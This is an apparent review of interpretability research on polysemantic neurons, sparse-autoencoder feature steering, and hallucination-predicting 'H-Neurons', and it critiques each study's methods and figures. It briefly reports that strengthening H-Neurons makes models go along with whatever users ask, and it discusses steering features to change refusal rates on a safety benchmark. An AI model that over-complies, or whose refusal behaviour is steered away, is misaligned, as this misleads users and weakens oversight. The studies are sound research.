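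SemanticLens can also search for neurons by concept, and Dreyer and colleagues used this to repair a classifier for melanoma, a skin cancer. They removed 40 of the 512 neurons in its last hidden layer because they responded to irrelevant features such as rulers, plasters and reddened skin. But when they gave other images a red tint, the repaired model's accuracy on non-melanoma cases still fell by more than 20%. Only retraining on altered images greatly reduced the problem. One possible reason that removing the neurons was not enough is that other neurons respond to redness as a secondary function. A search that represents each neuron by the average of its strongest examples could easily miss them.

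### Neuron embeddings for language models

The recipe works on text as well, and Foote found a way to do it without an outside model such as CLIP. Let h be the list of numbers that reaches a neuron and w the neuron's input weights. The neuron embedding is their element-by-element product:

e = h ⊙ w.

The first step in computing the neuron's activation is to add up the entries of e, so e shows where the activation came from. Suppose two words produce the inputs (3, 5, 0) and (0, 5, 3), and the neuron's weights are (1, 0, 1). Both weighted inputs add up to 3, so the neuron is equally active on both words. The inputs have a cosine of 0.74 because they share the large middle entry, to which the neuron gives no weight. The neuron's embeddings of the two words are (3, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 3). Their cosine is 0, which correctly indicates that the neuron responded to two different things.

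Foote applied this to GPT-2 small, using 10,000 web texts. For each neuron, he collected up to 100 examples with at least 75% of its maximum activation, taking the first he found rather than the strongest so that weaker responses would appear too. He then merged examples into clusters until the remaining clusters were more than 0.5 apart in cosine distance. Unlike PURE's version, this doesn't fix the number of clusters in advance.

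In one neuron, examples of the main function outnumbered those of a second function by almost 50 to 1, so someone reading the top 20 examples would probably see only the main function. A rare function like this could well matter for an error, since errors are often rare too. Another neuron had six clusters, but two of them concerned numbers of events, so the number of clusters can overstate the number of unrelated functions.

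Across all neurons, the median distance within clusters was 0.31 with the unweighted inputs and 0.21 with neuron embeddings, while the distance between clusters rose from 0.63 to 0.73. Foote takes this as a sign of better clusters, but multiplying by the weights changes the distances, so the figures could improve without any example moving to a better cluster. He supports the figures with examples and an interface for browsing the neurons, but not with a human study or an intervention.

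Foote also added a penalty for polysemanticity when training an SAE on a toy digit classifier. The average distance between a feature's examples fell from 0.21 to 0.08, but the share of features active on each input rose from 2.4% to 9.1%. Substituting the SAE's output for the original activations lowered the classifier's accuracy by 4.6 percentage points, compared with 1.5 for an ordinary SAE. Foote suspects that the features became broader. Vague features, as well as precise ones, can therefore have low polysemanticity scores.

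### The Polysemanticity Index

None of these scores has a natural threshold. In August 2025, Gupta and Kumar (2025), in *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions*, proposed comparing each neuron with a null, meaning a randomised version of the same data. They collect the 50 image patches that most activate a neuron, embed them with CLIP and try two to five clusters. They then calculate three scores:

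- S measures how well the clusters separate. For each patch, let a be its average distance to the rest of its own cluster and b its average distance to the nearest other cluster. S is the average of (b − a) / max(a, b).
- Q measures how closely the clusters match the dataset's class labels. It is 0 if the two are unrelated and 1 if they match perfectly.
- D measures how clearly each cluster can be named. CLIP compares the cluster with 1,602 short texts, and D is the gap between the best match and the second best, averaged over the clusters.

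For each score they generate 20 randomised versions and compute z, the number of standard deviations by which the real score exceeds the random average. The function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) converts this to a number between 0 and 1, and the index is the product

PSI = σ(z_S) × σ(z_Q) × σ(z_D).

A neuron at chance level on all three scores gets an index of 0.5³ = 0.125. If all three scores are two standard deviations above chance, each factor is 0.88 and the index is 0.68. If D falls to chance and the other two stay the same, the index drops to 0.39. The factors are multiplied so that only neurons that pass all three tests should get a high index.

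The tests have gaps, however. D measures whether each cluster has a clear name but not whether the names differ, so two clusters that both clearly match "dog" would score well. The null for S is hard to reconcile with the reported results. Gupta and Kumar say they randomise the embeddings by rotating them all together, which they note preserves distances. S depends only on distances, so the same clusters would get the same score after any rotation. Yet they report that S separates real neurons from the null perfectly in the network's last block of layers. Either they used a different null from the one they describe or something else produced the difference.

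The reported AUROC for the full index is 0.987 in that block of ResNet-50 and 0.940 in the block before it. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen real neuron scores higher than a randomly chosen null one, so guessing would give 0.5. (The paper's text also gives 0.599 for the last block, which contradicts its table.) Even if 0.987 is right, it shows only that real neurons have more structure than randomised data. A neuron that detects dog faces may have separate clusters for front and side views, and so score higher than null neurons without being polysemantic. The relevant test would check whether the index separates neurons with two known functions from neurons with one, as in SemanticLens's control grids.

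Gupta and Kumar also found higher scores in the last block than in the one before, and concluded that polysemanticity emerges with depth. But Q is higher when clusters match class labels, and neurons near the output tend to be more specific to classes, which may explain some of the rise.

Their robustness checks give a clearer reason for caution. Using 40 patches per neuron instead of 50 produced a ranking that correlated with the original at only 0.42, and using 10 lowered this to 0.21. A correlation of 0.42 after such a small change means an analyst's list of the most polysemantic neurons would look very different, although they call the rankings robust. Replacing CLIP's text encoder gave a correlation of 0.21 between the old and new values of D.

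Finally, they tested ten high-scoring neurons by replacing the image patch that most activated each neuron with another patch and measuring the change in the neuron's activation.

- A patch from the same cluster raised the activation by 0.15 on average, relative to the neuron's typical range.
- A patch from the neuron's other cluster significantly lowered it, as did a patch from an unrelated neuron.
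- A patch from the same cluster, inserted elsewhere in the image, had almost no effect at the original position.

Gupta and Kumar interpret this as evidence that the clusters are causally relevant, but the second result is evidence against this. Both clusters consist of patches that strongly activate the neuron, so if it responds to two independent things, swapping a patch from one cluster for a patch from the other should leave it highly active. The drop suggests that the neuron also depends on the surrounding image, or that the clusters don't isolate what it responds to. The experiment measured only the neuron's activation, so it doesn't show how either function affects the model's answer.

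### One word or two concepts

A neuron in a language model may appear to respond to two concepts because the same word expresses both. A neuron active on "bank" in a sentence about loans and in one about rivers looks polysemantic, but it may only detect the word "bank". Ait Hou and Hwa (2026) argue in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* that standard measures confuse such neurons with polysemantic ones and therefore overestimate superposition.

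They tested this with pairs of sentences containing 407 words that have several meanings. Some pairs shared the word but not its meaning, and others shared a meaning but used different words. They measured how similar the model's neuron activations were for each kind of pair, and compared them using

R = (same word, different meaning − different word, same meaning) / (both the same − both different).

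If the four similarities were 0.4, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.1, in that order, R would be 0.2 / 0.4 = 0.5. A positive value means that sharing a word makes activations more alike than sharing a meaning does. R was positive in all nine models, which had between 110 million and 70 billion parameters. In GPT-2 it fell from 0.74 in the first layer to 0.29 in the last. It was already 0.71 in the token representations before any layer had processed the context. Much of the overlap therefore probably comes from the input.

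Ait Hou and Hwa looked for form detectors, neurons that are consistently active on one word and much less active on others. They then compared each detector's average activation on two senses of its word. In GPT-2, 67.3% of form detectors did not distinguish the senses, meaning that the averages were less than half a standard deviation apart. Only 0.1% separated the senses strongly, with averages more than two standard deviations apart.

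Ait Hou and Hwa conclude that the neurons flagged as polysemantic are mostly detectors of word form. The 67.3% figure doesn't establish this, because it is a share of the form detectors and not of the flagged neurons. It also follows partly from the definition of a form detector, which must be about equally active in every sentence that contains its word. That requirement excludes most neurons that distinguish the word's senses. When they corrected a standard polysemanticity score for word form, only 6.5% of the flagged neurons in layer 6 lost the label, and the average across layers was 10.4%. They call this a conservative lower bound because the correction covers only the top 50 form detectors for each word. They also estimate that about 57% of the input pairs that activate a flagged neuron share a word, but this estimate applies only to words with several meanings.

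They then removed different groups of neurons from GPT-2 by replacing their activations with averages. The table shows the change in perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, so a positive change means worse predictions. Specificity is the size of the difference between the two changes. The results cover 53 words, with 142 neurons in each group.

| Neurons removed | Change on sense A | Change on sense B | Specificity |
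| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Selective for sense A | +0.55 | −0.10 | 0.66 |
| Selective for sense B | +0.10 | +2.62 | 2.52 |
| Ignoring sense | −0.07 | +0.17 | 0.24 |
| Random | −0.64 | −0.32 | 0.32 |

Ait Hou and Hwa report that removing sense-selective neurons was 6.6 times as specific as removing neurons that ignore sense. That figure matches the average of the scores for senses A and B (0.66 and 2.52) divided by the score for neurons that ignore sense (0.24), so most of it comes from sense B. Removing random neurons changed predictions on sense A by 0.64, more than the 0.55 from removing the neurons selective for it, though in the opposite direction. Random removal was also slightly more specific than removing neurons that ignore sense. The table therefore supports a causal role for the sense-B neurons but gives little reason to treat the neurons that ignore sense as a special group.

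SAE features have the same problem. Between 18% and 36% of the features active on these words did not distinguish between their senses, and quadrupling the number of features in the GPT-2 SAEs made little difference. Ait Hou and Hwa's main example is a feature that was about equally active on both senses of 232 words, including "foot", "church" and "kick". Neuronpedia labels it "intensifying adjectives and adverbs describing sound or scale", although it was active on 47.5% of all inputs. Ait Hou and Hwa say that it encodes word form, but it probably does something more general, because a feature active on so many different words can't indicate which one is present.

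The objection matters most when explaining what a neuron does. If a neuron's examples all contain "bank", an analyst shouldn't conclude that the network has packed finance and geography into one neuron to save space. The same doubt applies to the Bible-verse neurons. But a neuron that detects the word "bank" is a poor target for repairing an error about river banks, because changing it would also affect sentences about money. Ait Hou and Hwa found a small benefit from avoiding such neurons when they used ROME, a method that edits a model's weights to change a stored fact. Editing only the sense-selective neurons raised the selectivity score from 0.519 to 0.540.

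### Intervening on part of a neuron's range

If an analyst finds a polysemantic neuron, one option is to intervene only when it is performing the unwanted function. Haider and colleagues' method, NeuronLens, assumes that different concepts produce different levels of activation in the same neuron. It assigns each concept a range that covers about 98.76% of the neuron's activations on that concept. For a normal distribution, this is the mean plus or minus 2.5 standard deviations. NeuronLens sets the neuron to zero only when its activation falls within the target concept's range.

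Suppose a neuron's activation averages 2 on sports news and 5 on business news, with a standard deviation of 0.4 for both. The ranges extend 2.5 standard deviations on either side of the average, so they are 1 to 3 and 4 to 6. To remove the sports function, NeuronLens would set an activation of 2.3 to zero and leave an activation of 5.1 unchanged. But if the business average were 2.5, about 89% of the business activations would also fall between 1 and 3 and be set to zero. When the standard deviations are equal, two ranges are separate only if the averages are at least five standard deviations apart.

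Haider and colleagues found that when GPT-2 sorted news articles by topic, neurons 480 and 675 were both among the 5% most active on every topic. The activations of neuron 480 were partly separable by topic, while those of neuron 675 overlapped completely. They report that intervening only within a range of a neuron's activations, rather than switching off the whole neuron, reduced unintended effects on other concepts by up to 25 percentage points and had a similar effect on the target concept.

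The NeuronLens experiments use the class labels of whole texts as concepts, such as positive and negative film reviews, and treat each entry in a layer's output, where many functions mix, as a neuron. More than 60% of the top neurons for positive reviews were also top neurons for negative ones, compared with the 30% that two random selections of the same size would share. This may mean only that some neurons are highly active on every film review. To use NeuronLens on an error, an analyst would need enough labelled examples to estimate the neuron's activation range when it contributes to that error, and would have to check that this range differs from the one on correct answers.

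### Writing several labels per neuron

Another response is to describe each of a neuron's functions separately. *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, January 2026) does this with language models. One model writes a broad description of the texts that activate a neuron most. A second splits that description into single conditions, and the system groups conditions with similar meanings. For each group, another model repeatedly revises a label, using a score for how well the label predicts the neuron's activations.

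NeuronScope produced 4.5 to 5.5 labels per neuron in the four layers examined in Llama-3.1-8B, but 2.2 to 2.5 in Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B. The number of labels depends partly on how finely NeuronScope's second model divides a description, so Llama's neurons may not have twice as many functions. Liu and colleagues give no independent count to check the labels against.

NeuronScope's revision step raised the prediction score by about 0.05 to 0.10 in every layer tested, for instance from 0.453 to 0.508 in Llama's layer 5. This compares NeuronScope with the same system without revision. Both versions produce the same number of labels, so the result supports revising labels but doesn't test whether several labels are better than one. Revision also uses each attempt's score, so the final score should come from text that wasn't used in the revisions.

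Giving each neuron several labels would show dashboard users its secondary functions, including the lettering that might explain the ferry. It would also make misleading themes more likely. In the earlier example of 400 unrelated neurons, about four labels mentioned religion by chance. With five labels per neuron, about 20 would. A dashboard could limit this by showing only the label that best fits the text on which the model made its mistake.

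## Varying the strength of an intervention

A unit's label doesn't show how the unit affects the model's answers, and an ablation shows the effect at only one strength. Testing a range of strengths can reveal that the effect reverses, or that it appears only when the model is breaking down.

### How to run a sweep

An analyst who suspects that a unit causes an error could proceed as follows.

1. Choose the unit on one set of questions and sweep it on another.
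2. Decide what α does. Multiplying an activation, as researchers have done with neurons that predict hallucination, has no effect when the activation is zero. Adding a multiple of a feature's direction changes the model on every input.
3. Pick a range that includes the unit's normal activations, unlike Sandoval's sweep of eight neurons from 0 to −5, and extend it until the text breaks down. For a polysemantic neuron, the relevant activations may cover only part of its range, as NeuronLens assumes.
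4. At each strength, measure the error margin and the share of correct answers, both on the failing questions and on questions the model normally gets right.
5. Check that the text stays coherent. A model that repeats one word forever no longer claims that 9.11 is larger than 9.8, but nobody has repaired it.
6. Repeat the sweep with a matched random control. For a feature, this can be other features or a random direction in the layer's activations.

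A value of α is hard to interpret without knowing the size of the activations it changes. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, measured the average length of the activation vector (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) at one layer in each of three chat models. It was about 1,577 in Qwen3-1.7B, 772 in Gemma-2-2B and 35 in Llama-3.1-8B. Adding 10 times a direction of length 1 therefore adds a vector 0.6% as long as the average activation vector in Qwen, but 29% as long in Llama.

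The control must also match the total size of the intervention. Three perpendicular directions of length 1 add up to a vector of length √3, or about 1.73, so steering along all three at a strength of 200 changes the activations as much as steering along one at about 346. If the control steers a single feature at 200, any difference in results could come from the larger intervention rather than from combining features.

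### Steering grids

In May 2026, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen proposed the steering grid as a fuller test of a feature's label. One axis lists what the analyst steers: the feature alone, several features together, or a random direction that disturbs the activations by the same amount. The other axis lists steering strengths. They argue that the usual test covers only one cell, the feature alone at one typical strength.

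They worked with features that are active when small chat models answer open-ended questions, such as what fascinates the model. One feature in Qwen was labeled "AI self-disclaimer" because the answers that activated it most tended to open by denying that the model has personal thoughts or emotions. They added the feature's direction at five strengths, c, and collected 96 answers at each. The last column of the table is based on the number of different words divided by the total number.

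| Strength c | Answers with a disclaimer | Answers that a standard detector flags as broken | Variety of words, relative to c = 0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −1,000 | 3% | 10% | 0.58 |
| −500 | 73% | 0% | 0.94 |
| 0 | 88% | 0% | 1 |
| 500 | 34% | 0% | 0.46 |
| 1,000 | 0% | 2% | 0.16 |

Someone who tested only c = −500 would conclude that the feature has little effect on disclaimers. Testing only c = 500 would show a large drop in disclaimers, even though strengthening a disclaimer feature shouldn't remove them. At c = 500, the model writes in a contemplative voice about introspection and the nature of thought.

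Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen sort such responses into three classes:

- In a monotonic response, the effect keeps going the same way as c rises.
- In a mode switch, it reverses while the text stays coherent, because a second style takes over.
- In a breakdown, it reverses only because the text falls apart. For instance, another feature's topic words appeared in 51.4% of answers at c = 500 and 1.4% at c = 1,000, but the detector flagged 88.9% of the answers at 1,000 as broken.

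They treat the self-disclaimer feature as a mode switch, though they note that only 12 of the 96 answers at c = 500 were free of heavy repetition. A wrong label would explain the result more simply. When they showed two language-model labellers the unsteered answers that activated the feature most, both described introspective reflection and neither mentioned disclaimers. Strengthening an introspection feature should produce more introspection, and introspective marker words did rise from 0.62 to 15.2 per 100 words. The sweep was still useful because it exposed a bad label.

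Their cleaner example comes from Gemma. Moving from c = 0 to c = −200 lowered the share of answers with a disclaimer from 97.2% to 61.1% and raised the share in a collective "we" voice from 5.6% to 100%, with almost no loss of word variety. But neither share changed direction between −200 and 200. At positive values, the disclaimer share fell only at c = 400, where word variety was down by half. By their own definition, this looks like a monotonic response. At least 61% of the answers at −200 contained both a disclaimer and the "we" voice, so one style didn't simply replace the other.

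### A screen of 50 features

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen then looked for mode switches among the 50 Qwen features that best distinguished its typical introspective answers. They used a pre-registered rule, meaning one that they fixed before generating the data. They fixed it in July 2026, after they had already found the self-disclaimer example. For each feature, they chose as markers the nouns that occurred in at least three of its five most activating answers. The rule flags a mode switch if, at some strength, all of these hold:

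- The share of answers containing markers is at least 30 percentage points below its peak in the sweep.
- The standard detector flags fewer than 10% of the answers as broken.
- The text is less than twice as surprising as normal. Surprise is the average of −log p over the tokens, where p is the probability that the unsteered model gives each token.

The screen used five strengths and 12,000 generated answers. It classed 38 features as monotonic or flat, 11 as breakdowns and one as a possible mode switch. On inspection, the possible mode switch was also a breakdown. The detector missed it because the answers were strings of words separated by commas, and it flags only very short answers, the same word at least six times in a row, or a long run of one character.

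This doesn't show that mode switches are rare. The rule didn't flag even the self-disclaimer feature, because its markers became more common at c = 500 and its text was 6.8 times as surprising as normal. The third condition tends to reject real switches, because a real change of style makes text less predictable, and to admit broken text, because repetition makes it more predictable. Qwen's vocabulary had also shrunk to less than half its normal variety at the strengths that changed its style, so the screen had little coherent text to search. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen don't estimate how common mode switches are, and they recommend checking word variety in any steering experiment.

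### Whether other units compensate

Self-repair can make a unit's sweep look flat even if the model uses that unit. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen tested for this by steering three Qwen features together: the self-disclaimer feature, one for philosophy of mind and one for wonder. They report that steering any one of them at c = −500 did not disrupt unrelated tasks, but steering all three at that strength sometimes produced recipes with invented codes in place of ingredients. They conclude that the features can substitute for one another but the model needs some of them to write meaningful content.

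The joint push had an effective strength of about 955, so the fair comparison is with a single feature or random direction near −1,000.

| Intervention on Qwen | Answers with placeholder codes | Answers flagged as broken | Variety of words, relative to no steering |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Three features, c = −500 | 7 of 72 | 4.2% | 0.56 |
| One feature, c = −1,000 | 1 of 90 | 4.4% | 0.65 |
| 50 random directions, c = −1,000 | 6 of 2,400 | 8.5% | 0.65 |
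| Five other sets of three features, c = −500 | 0 of 360 | 8.3% to 54.2% | 0.30 to 1.17 |

The five other sets are the best control here because they consist of real features active on the unrelated tasks and push the model equally far. None produced placeholder codes, so this failure does seem specific to the original three, but the other sets broke more answers in other ways. The placeholder detector also seems tailored to the joint condition's failures, since one of its patterns, "Vc." followed by a number, occurs in a recipe from that condition.

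The evidence for compensation is weaker than the evidence that direction matters. The confidence intervals for 7 of 72 and 1 of 90 overlap slightly. In Llama, joint steering at c = −10 broke 5 of 24 answers on unrelated tasks, while steering a single feature at −10 broke none. Pushing the single feature as far as the joint steering did broke 3. In Gemma, joint steering at c = 200 broke 58.3% of answers. The closest single-feature setting pushed somewhat harder and broke 38.9%. Much of the difference between joint and single-feature steering at the same c may therefore come from the larger push that joint steering applies.

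Steering also probably did not remove anything the recipes depended on. The three features rank highly because they are much more active on introspective answers than on recipes and similar tasks, so subtracting 500 times a feature's direction from a recipe's activations probably adds a strong opposite signal. A more direct test would be to set features to zero where they are active, then record whether other units contribute more to the answer.

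### How much strength a feature needs

Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Steer*, tried to predict how hard a feature needs pushing. They define its steerability, α*, as the smallest α for which

B(α) − B(0) ≥ T,

where B measures the target behaviour and T is a fixed improvement. Their target behaviour was refusing requests from a safety benchmark, and T was 10 percentage points. They tested eight strengths from 0.25 to 20. If a model refuses 40% of requests without steering, 47% at α = 2 and 52% at α = 3, then α* is 3.

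Some features never reach the threshold, so their values are censored, and the analyst knows only that α* is above 20. Leaving them out would make features look easier to steer than they are. At layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B, 12 of 100 features were censored, and the median α* of the rest was 3. At layer 36 of Gemma-2-9B, 46 of 100 were censored, while in Llama-3.1-8B all 300 features reached the threshold.

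The best predictor of how much strength a feature needed was how crowded its surroundings were. Khan and colleagues measured crowding as the average cosine similarity between a feature's direction and those of its 50 nearest neighbours in the SAE, which can be calculated without running the language model. Features in more crowded surroundings usually needed less strength. The rank correlation was −0.546 at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, their strongest result, and about −0.2 in Llama.

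These figures leave out censored features. When Khan and colleagues included them, the correlation at layer 22 of Gemma-2-2B weakened from −0.512 to −0.222. Their regressions explained at most 7% of the variation in log α* on held-out features, so crowding can help researchers choose which features to try first but not what strength to use. In Qwen3-8B, crowded features were more likely to be censored, and crowding didn't predict α* among uncensored features.

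Crowding probably makes features easier to steer because a push along one direction also pushes along similar ones. In Gemma-2-9B, the neighbours of easily steered features were about 3.4 times as aligned with refusal as the neighbours of difficult ones. The feature that corrects an answer with the smallest push may therefore do so by moving a whole group, so the correction is poor evidence that this feature in particular was responsible for the error.

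The keyword test detected only 57.5% of refusals, and at α = 20 it agreed with an independent judge only half the time. Khan and colleagues shuffled and removed predictors as controls, but did not steer along random directions. Some features may therefore have reached the threshold because a strong push in any direction changed the refusal rate.

### Forecasting side effects

In June 2026, Duan asked in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* whether an analyst can identify features with few side effects before steering them. Duan measured the stability and collateral spread of 300 features in each of four models. A feature's stability is high if steering it changes the model's output scores in the same direction on different texts. Its collateral spread is the number of features in a later layer that change by more than 0.05, divided by the size of the effect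 on the output.

Duan then predicted both from information available before steering, including how crowded a feature's surroundings are, which other features are active with it, and how its direction directly affects the output scores. These predictions were better than ones based only on how often or how strongly a feature is active. The advantage was clear in GPT-2 small, Pythia-70M and Llama-3.1-8B, but weak in Gemma-2-2B.

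As a practical test, Duan ranked features that the prediction model had not seen, then steered them on new text. In GPT-2 small, the features with the best forecasts were more stable and had less collateral spread than those with the worst. In Pythia, only the gain in stability was statistically confirmed. In Llama and Gemma, only collateral spread improved, and in Gemma the improvement was partial.

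The most useful predictor also differed between models, so an analyst with a new model would have to steer a few hundred features to train the forecast before using it on other features. Duan used a single strength, α = 1, and justifies the predictors with an approximation for small changes. A feature with few side effects at α = 1 may have many at the strength needed to correct an error. The forecast can therefore shorten the list of candidate features, but the analyst still has to test those that remain at a range of strengths.

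### Whether discovery scores predict steering effects

Analysts usually use activity scores, such as the suspiciousness formulas for neurons, to choose which features to steer. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (October 2026), Guo, Li and Chen examined whether such scores provide any information about the effect of steering. They considered any score calculated only from a model's activations and outputs on ordinary prompts, including correlations, regression coefficients and differences between group averages.

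A two-unit example illustrates their theorem. Suppose units 1 and 2 have equal activations, x₁ = x₂, on every prompt, and the score of the correct answer equals that shared value. The following formulas all fit the data perfectly, but they predict different results if an analyst raises x₁ by 1 and leaves x₂ unchanged.

| Formula for the answer's score | Effect of raising unit 1 by 1 |
| --- | --- |
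| x₁ | +1 |
| x₂ | 0 |
| 2x₂ − x₁ | −1 |

No analysis of the same records can identify the right formula, because the two units never vary separately. More generally, the theorem shows that if an intervention moves the activations in a direction in which the recorded prompts don't vary, models that fit the records equally well can predict an effect of any size and sign. A correlation, significance test or regression coefficient alone therefore can't determine the effect of steering.

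This problem doesn't rule out using these scores to make a shortlist, and it doesn't apply to gradients, which come from the network itself, or to directions in which the prompts do vary. A large and varied set of prompts might avoid it, although a regression could still be misleading if the model's response is curved. Guo and colleagues compared only prompts with the same task, answer and length, which left at most 11 in a group. Eleven prompts can vary in at most ten independent directions, while each activation vector in their four models has between 768 and 4,096 entries. The median share of the steering push outside the recorded variation was over 99.9%.

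They then measured the gap on tasks such as naming capitals and adding numbers. For each task, they took the ten features with the largest regression coefficients and steered them up and down by a quarter of a standard deviation. The answer's probability changed by a median of 0.02% to 0.09%, depending on the model. A 0.09% change would move a probability of 50% only to about 50.05%.

The change is so small partly because the push was small, so it doesn't show that these features can't be steered. The comparison with the regression is more informative. The coefficients were typically 130 to 400 times as large as the measured effect per unit of push. They also had the opposite sign for 50%, 43%, 21% and 40% of the feature and task pairs in the four models, though Guo and colleagues calculate that noise in the coefficients alone would produce opposite signs in about 48% of pairs. The evidence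 is firmer for the 80 pairs in which both the coefficient and the gradient were significantly different from zero, of which 22 had opposite signs.

When the push was small, gradients predicted the direction of the effect for all 380 pairs. This is close to guaranteed, because almost any curve is nearly straight over such a short distance. When the push was as large as the feature's highest recorded activation, the gradient still gave the right direction for 93% to 98% of pairs, but its estimate of the effect's size was off by more than half for 7% to 15%. At five times that strength, the estimate was off by more than half for 39% to 60%.

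Guo and colleagues also switched off single features that another activity score had selected. Among the features that had any effect, gradients predicted the sign of the effect in 91% to 97% of cases and the regression in 17% to 35%. The regression did poorly partly because it used activations only from the last token of the prompt. Many of these features are never active there, so it often predicted zero, which Guo and colleagues counted as wrong.

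These results support screening candidates by gradient before testing them directly, but the ranking should keep the sign. Guo and colleagues compared methods by the absolute size of the effects, so a feature could do well in their comparison by making correct answers less likely.

### Strengths beyond the natural range

Choosing α by its results can lead to overshoot, in which the best strength pushes a unit further than it ever moves in normal use. This could happen with the method Dimakopoulos, Cohen and Konstas (2026) use in *MoRFI*. They fine-tuned three models on question sets in which the share of facts new to the model ranged from 0% to 100%. The more new facts a set contained, the more test questions the model got wrong.

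MoRFI looks for SAE features whose average activation rises or falls steadily as the share of new facts increases. To qualify, a feature must be among the 1,000 with the largest change in each of 1,000 resampled datasets. The researchers then steer each qualifying feature in a model trained only on new facts, first at a strength of 40% of the average activation length. They keep the 40 features that most improve accuracy and search for the best strength for each. Steering single features recovered some of the lost accuracy. A model fine-tuned only on known facts also correctly recalled between 72% and 87% of the recovered facts.

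Dimakopoulos and colleagues select the strength that gives the highest accuracy, which may not be the strength that reverses the effect of fine-tuning. Suppose fine-tuning lowers a feature's activation from 5 to 3, and accuracy is highest when steering raises it to 9. That increase of 6 is three times the original drop of 2. If the lower activation alone had caused the errors, returning it to 5 should have been enough to fix them. The extra increase may compensate for changes in other features, or it may improve accuracy in a way unrelated to the original fault. Reporting accuracy at 5 as well as at 9 would show how much of the recovery comes from undoing the drop.

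A theory of the best intervention doesn't necessarily remove the need to search for α. Morise (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, compares how often each feature is active in two sets of text. If these shares are p and q, the feature's divergence is

H((p + q)/2) − ½H(p) − ½H(q),

where H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p). The divergence is 0 if p and q are equal. With logarithms to base 2, it is about 0.28 if the feature is active on 80% of one set and 20% of the other. Morise combines features into a steering direction that should bring the total divergence from a target set as low as possible.

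The calculation determines the direction, but Morise still tests a range of strengths, α. In a test of making Llama-3.1-8B ask a chosen type of question, such as one about causes or alternatives, raising α produced more questions of that type but eventually made them less fluent. Morise reports the best result among settings with a quality score of at least 4.5 out of 5, or at least 4.9 in a second test on Gemma-2-9B. The best α therefore depends partly on how much loss of quality a researcher accepts. Morise also picks α on the same 200 samples that provide the final score, which makes the result look somewhat better than it would on new samples.

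### What a smooth curve proves

If the error margin falls steadily as an analyst turns a unit up or down, this smooth dose-response curve is good evidence that the intervention affects the answer, but much weaker evidence that the unit caused the error. Agreement across many strengths makes it less likely that the effect is a fluke at one setting.

An intervention's effect almost always varies smoothly with its strength, because a language model's output scores normally change continuously with its activations. Small changes to the activations in almost any direction, including random ones, have small and roughly proportional effects. Averages can also hide sudden changes. If 100 answers each flip from wrong to right at a different strength, the error rate still falls gradually.

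Changing a unit can correct an answer even if the unit played no part in the error. Suppose a model should answer "Paris", and a certain unit raises the score of "Paris" but has an activation of zero on this question. Turning it up will smoothly lower the wrong answer's margin over "Paris" until the model answers correctly. If the unit is also at zero on similar questions that the model answers correctly, its inactivity doesn't explain the mistake.

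The most informative part of the curve lies between the unit's activation on the wrong answer and its usual activation on right answers to similar questions. If the margin drops below zero within that range, and matched random units have no such effect, a normal change in this unit is enough to correct the answer. If the margin drops below zero only far outside that range, the analyst can steer the answer with this unit but may not have found the cause of the error.

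## Neurons that predict hallucination, and attempts to repeat the finding

A language model hallucinates when it gives a false answer as if it were fact. *H-Neurons* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reported that fewer than 0.1% of a model's neurons are enough to predict when this will happen, and that strengthening those neurons makes the model more likely to go along with whatever the user asks. In 2026, several other researchers repeated or adapted the work, so there is more evidence on this claim than on most neuron-level explanations of errors.

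### Selecting the neurons

Gao and colleagues asked each model questions from TriviaQA, a collection of general-knowledge questions with short answers, and sampled ten responses to each. For each model, they kept 1,000 questions that it got right all ten times and 1,000 that it got wrong all ten times without declining to answer. They then used GPT-4o to mark the tokens that contained the answer, such as "Paris" in "The answer is Paris".

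They measured each neuron's contribution at each token with a quantity called CETT:

CETT_j = |z_j| × ‖w_j‖ / ‖h‖.

Here z_j is the neuron's activation, w_j is the vector of weights that carries it into the layer's output, h is the MLP's whole output and ‖·‖ is the length of a vector. If a neuron has an activation of −2, its weight vector has length 0.5 and the output has length 20, its CETT is 2 × 0.5 / 20 = 0.05. Even a very active neuron therefore gets a low score if its outgoing weights are tiny.

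Gao and colleagues describe CETT as a measure of causal efficacy, but it measures only a neuron's effect on its own layer. It also doesn't capture the direction of that effect, so a neuron that makes the wrong answer more likely can get the same score as one that makes it less likely.

Each response supplied two lists of CETT values, one averaged over the answer tokens and one over the remaining tokens. A classifier learned to separate the answer tokens of wrong responses from everything else, so that it would ignore neurons that are active on any factual claim or throughout a response. (The equation printed for the labels marks correct answers as the positive class, which contradicts the text and is presumably a misprint.) Training minimised

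prediction error + λ × (|θ₁| + |θ₂| + …),

where θ_j is the weight on neuron j. The second term is an L1 penalty, which pushes most weights to exactly zero. Gao and colleagues called the neurons with positive weights H-Neurons.

The value of λ determines how many neurons remain. Gao and colleagues chose the value that maximised the sum of the classifier's accuracy on held-out examples and the model's accuracy on TriviaQA with the selected neurons suppressed. This favours neurons that can be suppressed without lowering TriviaQA accuracy, so a later finding that suppressing them does not lower it would not be independent evidence.

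### Detection on six models

For the main test, Gao and colleagues sampled one response per question and kept equal numbers of right and wrong ones. They tested the TriviaQA classifier on more TriviaQA questions, general questions from NQ-Open, biomedical questions from BioASQ, and questions about invented entities, such as who makes a medicine that doesn't exist. As a control, they trained classifiers on the same number of randomly chosen neurons. Each cell below gives the percentage accuracy with H-Neurons, then with random neurons.

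| Model | H-Neurons per 100,000 neurons | TriviaQA | NQ-Open | BioASQ | Invented entities |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral-7B | 35 | 78.4 / 61.7 | 71.5 / 56.1 | 75.5 / 59.4 | 91.1 / 80.9 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 1 | 81.0 / 61.1 | 71.3 / 56.8 | 69.5 / 52.8 | 86.6 / 57.4 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 10 | 76.9 / 62.0 | 70.7 / 59.7 | 71.0 / 56.0 | 71.9 / 56.9 |
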